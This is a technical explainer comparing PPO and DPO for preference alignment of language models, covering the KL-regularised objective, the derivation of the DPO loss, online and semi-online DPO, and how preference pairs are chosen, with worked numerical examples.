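# On-policy DPO and PPO for preference alignment: fresh preference pairs, margins and failure patterns

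## The shared objective and the two training methods

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers apply them late in training, after the model has learned from a large amount of text and from examples of good answers. In PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes responses, a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. DPO takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, with no scoring model in its loss. OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a scoring model to human choices and then trains the language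 model against it. A Stanford group published DPO in 2023 as a simpler way to reach the same optimum.

In both DPO and PPO, the model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Both methods derive from the same objective, which has an exact solution that can be written in one line. Most of their practical differences come from how each one approaches that solution.

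### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training on preferences usually starts from supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The resulting checkpoint is normally the starting point of the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the *reference policy*, from which the trained policy should not drift too far. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

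Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so the next stage collects comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 pairs. Each pair has a *chosen* response $y_c$ and a *rejected* response $y_r$. Pairs from one ranking reuse the same responses, and when the OpenAI team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the scoring model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch element prevented the overfitting.

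To turn choices into scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

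The gap between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring one wins. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. It typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. Fitting it means minimising

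$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on the score gap. Notice that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing here. The OpenAI team used that freedom for housekeeping, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. DPO depends on it completely, as the derivation below shows.

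InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In cross-validation, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by labellers outside it. Pooling data from different raters also creates a modelling problem. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley-Terry model for most of their analysis but concede that it is not a reasonable assumption for pooled data. If two groups have different hidden scores, their combined votes need not fit any single set of scores. This weakness affects both DPO and PPO as used in RLHF.

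### Expected reward under a KL budget

Given a reward function, the shared objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over responses that the policy itself produces. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having the penalty at all: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

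The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

So one takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by an exponential of its reward, and divides by the normaliser $Z(x)$ to make the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Write $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and merge it with the penalty; the objective for one prompt becomes

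$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, the reward model scores them 2 and 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. Dividing the score gap of 1 by $\beta$ gives 2, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises the probability of A from 40% to 83%. The objective is 1.40 at the reference policy, 1.63 at the optimum, and 1.54 for a policy that always answers A. Always answering A earns the most reward, but moving there from the optimum increases the KL penalty by more than it increases the reward.

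Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the same solution in terms of log-odds, and this form is the handiest one to remember:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c|x)}{\pi^*(y_r|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

The optimal policy's log-odds between two responses equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the score gap divided by $\beta$. The better response can therefore remain the less probable one. If the reference favours B by 20 to 1 in the toy case, the optimal policy gives A only 27% of the time. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 raises that to 73%.

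The solution depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. It often helps to think in terms of a limit on KL instead. In the original toy case, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 raises the optimal policy's KL from 0.12 to 0.39 to 0.92, and its expected reward from 1.64 to 1.83 to almost exactly 2. Each further unit of KL adds less reward, so comparing two training methods by reward alone is nearly meaningless if one has a far higher KL.

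Rafailov and colleagues plotted this trade-off by training GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They varied the KL target for PPO and $\beta$ for DPO, and measured reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO reached higher reward at every level of KL, even against a version of PPO with direct access to the classifier. Since both methods have the same objective, the gap shows how well each one optimised it on this task. The experiment covers only one easy task and one small model, but it shows that PPO can fall short of the optimum it shares with DPO, even when it is given the true reward.

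### One step of PPO

Text consists of discrete tokens, so one cannot directly backpropagate from the reward through the sampled tokens to the policy's parameters. PPO instead estimates the direction of improvement from samples.

A step begins with the current policy writing responses to a batch of prompts. No human labels are necessary at this point; InstructGPT's 31,000 PPO prompts had none. The reward model then gives each finished response one score. The penalty, by contrast, applies at every token. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets it out, token $t$ receives

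$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\big),$$

and the last token receives the reward model's score on top. Summed over the response, this is the score minus $\beta$ times the log-probability change from the reference, and its average over samples is exactly the shared objective. The experiments in that paper used $\beta = 0.05$, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to over-optimise and can tolerate a looser penalty. Oddly, given that only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ should matter, PPO in those experiments proved quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges.

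A raw score is a poor training signal. A score of 2 is good news on a prompt where the policy usually gets 1 and bad news where it usually gets 3. PPO therefore trains a *value model*, which predicts, from the prompt and the tokens so far, how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* of a token is how much better things turned out than that prediction. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use,

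$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the value model's prediction, $s_t$ is the text so far, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one token. With $\lambda$ near 0 the estimate leans on the value model, which lowers noise but brings in the value model's errors; with $\lambda$ near 1 it leans on what actually happened. The value model itself trains by squared error against the rewards that came in. InstructGPT's value model started as a copy of its reward model.

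The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest. Sampling is expensive, so one wants several passes over each batch, but the more the policy changes, the less the old samples represent it. PPO handles this with a ratio, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t|\cdot)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|\cdot)$, between the policy's present probability for a token and its probability when it wrote the batch. The quantity to maximise is

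$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability is 20% above the old value, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability is 20% below. The minimum makes this limit one-sided. If the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still corrects it.

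The clip earned its place by experiment. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Penalising the KL divergence from the previous policy, which was their main alternative, reached 0.74 at best. These were tiny networks moving simulated limbs, so the numbers carry over to language models only as a warning about oversized updates. (That alternative also has a coefficient called $\beta$, which is a source of confusion. It restrains each update relative to the policy just before it. In preference training $\beta$ restrains the whole run relative to the reference policy, and the clip does the local work.)

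Many comparisons since 2025 use a relative of PPO called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. GRPO drops the value model. Instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. A response's advantage is its score minus the group mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the token rewards into the loss as a separate term, as *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows in a side-by-side comparison with PPO. Dropping the value model saves a great deal of memory, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more samples per prompt.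 If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. In one variant, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It also uses each batch for only one update, because PPO's justification for reusing old samples relies on token-level advantages that GRPO does not have.

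### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the exact solution and reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ell^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad \ell^*(y) = \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

where $\ell^*(y)$ is the change in the response's log-probability between the reference policy and the optimal one.

Any reward function can therefore be recovered from its optimal policy, up to the normaliser. The normaliser looks fatal, since computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response to the prompt. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt:

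$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta\,\big[\ell^*(y_c) + \log Z(x)\big] - \beta\,\big[\ell^*(y_r) + \log Z(x)\big] = \beta\,\big[\ell^*(y_c) - \ell^*(y_r)\big].$$

The two normaliser terms cancel. What remains is made of log-probabilities that a language model can compute in one pass over each response. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, write $\ell_\theta(y)$ for its own log-probability change from the reference, and call the result the *implicit reward margin*:

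$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the scores replaced by changes in the policy's own log-probabilities. Fitting the policy and fitting a reward model are therefore the same classification problem, which is what the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to.

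The gradient shows what the loss does to a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big)\Big].$$

Gradient descent on the DPO loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with a weight of $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta$ is the pair's margin. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every weight is one half. The weight falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to about 0.95 at −3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the language model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes, so both probabilities can fall while the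 margin grows.

The weight depends on movement away from the reference, whatever the absolute probabilities are. If the reference makes B 20 times as likely as A and training has reduced that ratio to 3, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the margin is 0.95 and the weight has dropped to 0.28, although the policy still favours B. For a score gap of 1, the optimum of the shared objective has B about 2.7 times as likely as A, so the shrinking weight is consistent with the objective. Yang and colleagues regard this as a trap, because the loss keeps improving while the policy still favours the rejected response, but an objection to that outcome is properly an objection to the reference policy or to $\beta$.

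The original form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Ideally the reference policy generates both responses in each pair, but this is rarely true of public datasets. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses. They use $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. DPO training needs two models, the policy and the reference, while PPO also needs a reward model and a value model. Lambert adds in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that computing the reference log-probabilities once in advance can halve peak memory. The DPO loss does not require pre-collected pairs, however, so the current policy can also generate both responses during training.

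### Both updates on the same prompt

In the earlier toy prompt, responses A and B have scores of 2 and 1, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%, and $\beta = 0.5$. Each response is a single token, and training has so far moved the policy to 50% A and 50% B.

For PPO, suppose the batch holds one sample of each response. A's probability has risen from its reference value, so the penalty term lowers its reward to $2 - 0.5\log(0.5/0.4) = 1.89$. B's probability has fallen, so the same term raises its reward slightly to $1 - 0.5\log(0.5/0.6) = 1.09$. An accurate value model predicts the average, 1.49, so the advantages are +0.40 for A and −0.40 for B.

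For DPO, A is the chosen response and B the rejected one. The margin is $0.5\,[\log(0.5/0.4) - \log(0.5/0.6)] = 0.20$, so the weight is $\sigma(-0.20) = 0.45$. Multiplying the weight by $\beta$ gives a push of 0.22.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the scores | 2 and 1, as numbers | A beats B |
| Weight on each response | advantages of +0.40 and −0.40 | +0.22 and −0.22 |
| Gradient on the log-odds of A over B | 0.20 | 0.22 |
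| Limit within this batch | gradient vanishes at 60% A | none |
| Where the gradient reaches zero over the whole run | 83% A | depends on the labels |

The two gradients are almost the same here, partly by coincidence. The last two rows matter more. PPO's clip removes the incentive to go beyond 60% A on this batch, so PPO must then draw new samples from the policy. As A becomes more common, its penalty grows. At 83%, the penalised rewards of A and B are equal, so both advantages are zero and PPO stops at the exact solution.

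Unlike PPO, DPO keeps pushing toward A if A wins every comparison. The weight is still 0.27 at 83% A and 0.08 at 99%, and the loss keeps falling all the way to 100%. For DPO to stop at the right place, B must sometimes win. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 means that A should win 73% of comparisons. If the dataset contains the pair in those proportions, the pushes toward A and B balance when $\sigma(m_\theta) = 0.73$. This happens at a margin of 1, or 83% A, which is also where PPO stops.

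So DPO infers the size of a score gap from how often the labels for a pair disagree. It cannot do this when each pair has only one label, or when a reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, build their instruction-following pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses, so the loss does not distinguish small score gaps from large ones. Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as set explicitly by $\beta$, because the loss leads directly to the solution for that $\beta$. This is right when the minimum is finite. But when one response wins every comparison in a pair, that pair has no finite minimum, and the KL at the end of a run depends on the learning rate, when training stops, and any other pairs that counteract it.

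### Why equal optima do not give equal results

The two methods are equivalent when the policy can represent any distribution over responses and the dataset covers all the responses that matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove the exact solution for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can give any response any probability, independently of the others. A neural network cannot do this, because updating it on one response changes the probabilities of others. Recovering the optimal policy from preferences also requires enough comparisons, across all the responses that matter, for the win rates to match the Bradley-Terry probabilities, but real datasets hold only a few responses per prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues also point out that DPO does not guarantee that lowering the loss raises expected reward during training.

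Yang and colleagues add a further condition, arguing that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. The algebra above does not require this. The inversion holds for any reward and any reference policy with nonzero probabilities, even when $\pi^*$ still favours the worse response, and in those cases PPO and DPO have the same target. Yang and colleagues are right that the optimum can favour the worse response, which is useful to know, but the equivalence breaks down when the conditions on data and policy class fail.

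Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO can reach through a learned reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach every policy that minimises the DPO loss. The additional policies put probability on responses that appear in no preference pair. The proof relies on a response with zero probability under the reference policy, which Rafailov and colleagues rule out by assumption, so the strict theorem is somewhat fragile. The practical concern behind it is less fragile. PPO samples responses outside the dataset during training and applies the KL penalty to each of them. In DPO, the reference policy enters the loss only through the two responses in each pair, so the probabilities of other responses depend on how the network generalises.

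*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF under unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from what the models can represent. If the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the true optimum, the methods perform equally well. If only the policy falls short, RLHF still finds the best policy available, because it maximises the objective within the restricted class. DPO may not, because it finds the policy that best classifies the pairs, which need not be the best policy. If only the reward model falls short, DPO has the advantage, because RLHF optimises an incorrect reward that DPO never uses. If both fall short, either method can do better. Generating new pairs during training does not necessarily help DPO when the policy is restricted. Shi and colleagues construct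 a case where online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampler designed to make its loss track the true objective.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the same failure geometrically. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express as log-probability changes. This recovers the true reward if it lies inside that set. Typically it lies outside, and the result then depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The paper shows that the resulting policy can reverse preferences or even earn less average reward than the starting policy.

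Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-large with a safety dataset, three random seeds, and a known reward model as the ground truth. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and separately weakened the learned reward model by training only its last block and output head. As they had predicted, RLHF beat DPO when the policy was weak and lost when the reward model was weak. These runs confirm the direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size in practice, because they are small and freezing layers only crudely approximates the limits of a large model.

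Shi and colleagues argue that the restriction on the policy is more common in practice. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that might follow. The policy's target therefore depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities for possible continuations, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. They show this in a two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward at the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a reward model can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than $d/n$. For $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, these rates differ by a factor of roughly 14, ignoring constants. The bound for the reward model assumes an estimator that exploits the sparsity, which ordinary reward model training does not do explicitly.

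Swamy and colleagues reach a similar explanation, starting from a proof that RLHF and DPO return the same policy when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, given exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the solution. Neither a reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information to the preference data. If two-stage RLHF works better in practice, they argue, this is probably because judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one, and training against a simple judge narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple judges. To test this, they trained models on a summarisation task with the DPO loss throughout, using pairs either from the fixed dataset or from fresh samples that a reward model had ranked. PPO's loss therefore cannot explain any advantage the fresh samples had in these experiments.

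## Drawing preference pairs from the current policy

The DPO loss needs only two responses and a label for each prompt, so it has the same form on a fixed dataset and on fresh samples. Researchers usually call these settings "offline" and "online", but each term combines three things: which model wrote the responses, how far the policy has moved since then, and who decides which response is better.

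The usual definitions do not quite separate responses written by the current policy from those written a round ago. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call training on-policy when the current policy wrote both responses, and online when a judge also labels them immediately. Responses from a round ago meet neither definition, yet the paper's table of methods lists iterative DPO, which regenerates its data once a round, as both on-policy and online. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote that such batched algorithms are only partly online, but call them all on-policy for short.

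Preference pairs generated by a different model are off-policy from the first update. Pairs generated by the policy's own starting checkpoint are on-policy at the first update, but become outdated as training changes the policy. The mismatch with another model's text can be large. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower log-probabilities to responses from PaLM 2-S, a Google model, than to its own. Labelling is a separate choice, since the judge or reward model can be older or newer than the responses it labels.

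### Updates between synchronisations

A training run of this kind typically keeps two copies of the policy. The trainer updates one copy, and the generator writes responses with the other, which may be slightly out of date. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the whole range of setups with one number, $s$, the number of updates the trainer makes before its weights are copied to the generator again.

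| Form of DPO | Updates between synchronisations | Age of the generator, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | $s = \infty$ | grows throughout the run |
| Iterative | one round, often a full pass over the prompts | up to one round |
| Semi-online | a few, up to about 100 | 0 to $s-1$ |
| Online | $s = 1$ | 0 |

The offline row assumes that the pairs were sampled from the starting checkpoint. In the iterative algorithm that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round draws a new batch of pairs from the latest policy and minimises the DPO loss on that batch. The starting checkpoint remains the reference in every round.

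The border between iterative and semi-online training depends on the size of the prompt set. For instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so an interval of 100 updates spans about three passes over the data. For mathematics, they used roughly 257,000 problems in batches of 64, so the same interval covers about a fortieth of one pass. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the loss as well as on $s$.

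The interval $s$ can also be varied in PPO and GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at $s = 1$, but later work uses much longer intervals. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares methods at intervals from 8 to 128 updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a GRPO variant with modified clipping that makes 4,096 updates from four rounds of sampling. A comparison of "online GRPO" with "semi-online DPO" therefore varies both the loss and the age of the samples.

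### One step of online DPO

With a generator, a trainer and a judge in place, each step is simple:

1. The generator writes $K$ responses to each prompt in the batch.
2. The judge scores the responses or compares them.
3. A selection rule picks one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.
4. The trainer computes the log-probabilities of both under the policy and the reference, and takes a gradient step on the DPO loss.
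5. After every $s$ updates, the trainer copies its weights to the generator and, optionally, to the reference.

Online AI feedback, from Guo and colleagues, is an early fully online version with $K = 2$, $s = 1$ and a fixed reference. Their policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in its family, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The judge was given the prompt and both responses and answered "1" or "2". To cancel its bias toward whichever response came first, they ran it in both orders, averaged the two probabilities, and used the preferred response as the chosen one. Training used $\beta = 0.1$ and batches of 128 prompts, and the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples. No individual user could label that many, which is one reason to use a model as the judge.

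The judge agreed with human raters on 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task. That is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other, although the tasks differ. Asking the judge to prefer short answers cut the policy's average response from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking it to prefer very short ones cut the average to 40. Neither change needed a new reward model.

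Online DPO needs a judge or reward model again, alongside the policy and the reference, but still no value model. Its results depend heavily on the quality of the judge. On a summarisation task, Guo and colleagues kept the policy and the loss the same and changed the size of the judge. Against offline DPO with human labels, the online policy won 82% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as its judge but only 36% with PaLM 2-XS, so fresh responses did not make up for the smaller judge's poor labels.

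They also tried online DPO with an ordinary reward model, and it won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version with the large judge. Their explanation is that a reward model fitted to old responses judges new ones badly. That may be right, but a large general model may also just be a better judge, and the test does not separate the two. (The evaluator was itself a language model, Gemini Pro.)

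Updating the reference model changes which model the penalty keeps the policy close to. *BPO* (2024) argues for penalising distance from the model that generated the samples, because the trust region should be centred on that model. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed for instruction following, but updated it together with the generator in their semi-online and online runs on mathematics.

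### Choosing the pair

When a reward model gives numerical scores, the usual rule is to take the highest-scoring of the $K$ responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. A larger $K$ widens the expected score gap. If a prompt's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the expected gap is $1.1\sigma_r$ for two samples, $2.3\sigma_r$ for five and $5.5\sigma_r$ for 200.

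A wider score gap between the chosen and rejected responses does not always make a better preference pair. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised $K$ from 5 to 200 and found that best-versus-worst pairs stopped helping and sometimes did harm, most clearly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then took seven points on each prompt's score distribution (the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean), built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings, and trained four models on each dataset. In most cases, the best pairing was a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, about three points above best-versus-worst. Pairing two high-scoring responses, at two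 and one standard deviations above the mean, gave 34.6%.

The best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of those they tracked, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. A plausible explanation is that the worst of 200 responses is often broken in some obvious way, so the model learns little from avoiding it. Their practical recipe pairs the best of all $K$ samples with the worst of a random five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 below. The recipe worked, though the exact position of the rejected response probably matters less than the grid suggests. All the responses were sampled from the starting checkpoint before training, so these were offline runs on the model's own responses, and the best $K$ could be different at $s = 1$.

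Mathematics problems with checkable answers need another rule, because every response is either right or wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues pick one correct and one incorrect response at random. If all $K$ responses are right, or all are wrong, no pair exists and the trainer skips the prompt. GRPO loses the same prompts. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, the chance of a skip is $p^K + (1-p)^K$. With eight samples, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.9$ and 92% at $p = 0.99$. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, skipping removed roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch.

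Training on a single random pair also leaves most of the responses unused. For example, five correct and three incorrect responses can form 15 pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues tried averaging the DPO loss over all such pairs, but this made no substantial difference.

### The expected update on fresh pairs

We draw $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently from the current policy. Let $P$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, let $m$ be the implicit reward margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, and let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$.

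With probability $P$, $y_1$ is the chosen response, and the DPO gradient gives a step of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)(g_1 - g_2)$. With probability $1-P$ the roles swap, the margin becomes $-m$, and the step is $-\beta\,\sigma(m)(g_1 - g_2)$. Since $\sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$, the average is

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P - \sigma(m))\,(g_1 - g_2)\big].$$

Here $\sigma(m)$ is the win probability for $y_1$ implied by the policy's log-probabilities, so each step reduces the gap between it and the judge's win probability. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) derives the same factor for an arbitrary sampling distribution. The sampler determines how often each pair appears but does not change the factor. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum of the shared objective makes the factor zero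 for every pair, so it is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO. This is why DPO can use old samples without PPO's probability ratio. The drawback of old samples is that DPO then updates on pairs the policy no longer produces.

The derivation treats the sampled responses as fixed. The parameters also affect which responses are sampled, so a full gradient of the loss would include that effect. Guo and colleagues exclude it with a stop-gradient on both sampling and labelling, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) marks the sampling policy with a separate symbol for the same reason. Leaving it out is sensible because the missing term would make low-loss pairs more common, and these are pairs that are easy to classify, whether or not either response is good.

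Now suppose that the policy and the reference coincide, as they do at the start of training. Every margin is zero and $\sigma(m) = \tfrac12$. The average of $g$ over the policy's own samples is always zero, so the constant $\tfrac12$ drops out. Swapping the names of the two responses shows that they contribute equally, which leaves

$$\Delta_{\text{DPO}} = 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[P\,g_1\big] = 2\beta\,\nabla_\theta W, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_\theta,\; y_2 \sim \bar\pi}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\big],$$

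where $\bar\pi$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. So the first step of on-policy DPO is a policy-gradient step on the win rate against the policy itself. Both cancellations need fresh pairs. With another model's responses, the average of $g$ is generally not zero and the result fails.

The selection rule changes what this first step optimises. Under best-versus-worst selection from $K$ samples, ignoring ties, the step is a policy gradient with

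$$\frac{\beta K}{2}\big[q^{K-1} - (1-q)^{K-1}\big]$$

in place of the reward, where $q$ is the share of the policy's own responses that score lower. With $K = 2$, a response at the 75th percentile gets half the weight of the very best one. With $K = 8$ it gets 13%, so nearly all of the learning comes from the extremes. For random correct-versus-incorrect pairs, the average step on a prompt that yields a pair is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which raises the log-odds of a correct answer. Harder problems therefore count for more. With eight samples, and allowing for skipped prompts, a problem with a 10% success rate has 1.6 times the weight, per unit of accuracy gained, of one with a 50% success rate.

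### How close this comes to PPO

After the first step the margins are no longer zero, and the natural comparison is with the gradient of the shared objective. With $\Delta r$ for the score gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$, that gradient can also be written over fresh pairs:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r - m)\,(g_1 - g_2)\big].$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $P = \sigma(\Delta r)$, so DPO has $\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(m)$ where the policy gradient has $\Delta r - m$. Near zero, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. When the score gap $\Delta r$ and the margin $m$ are small, an on-policy DPO step is therefore approximately $\beta/2$ times a policy-gradient step on the objective that PPO maximises.

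The two diverge when the gaps are large. If $\Delta r = 5$ and $m = 3$, the linear approximation to the DPO factor is 0.5 but the true value is 0.04, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. DPO therefore makes only small updates to make a near-certain preference more certain.

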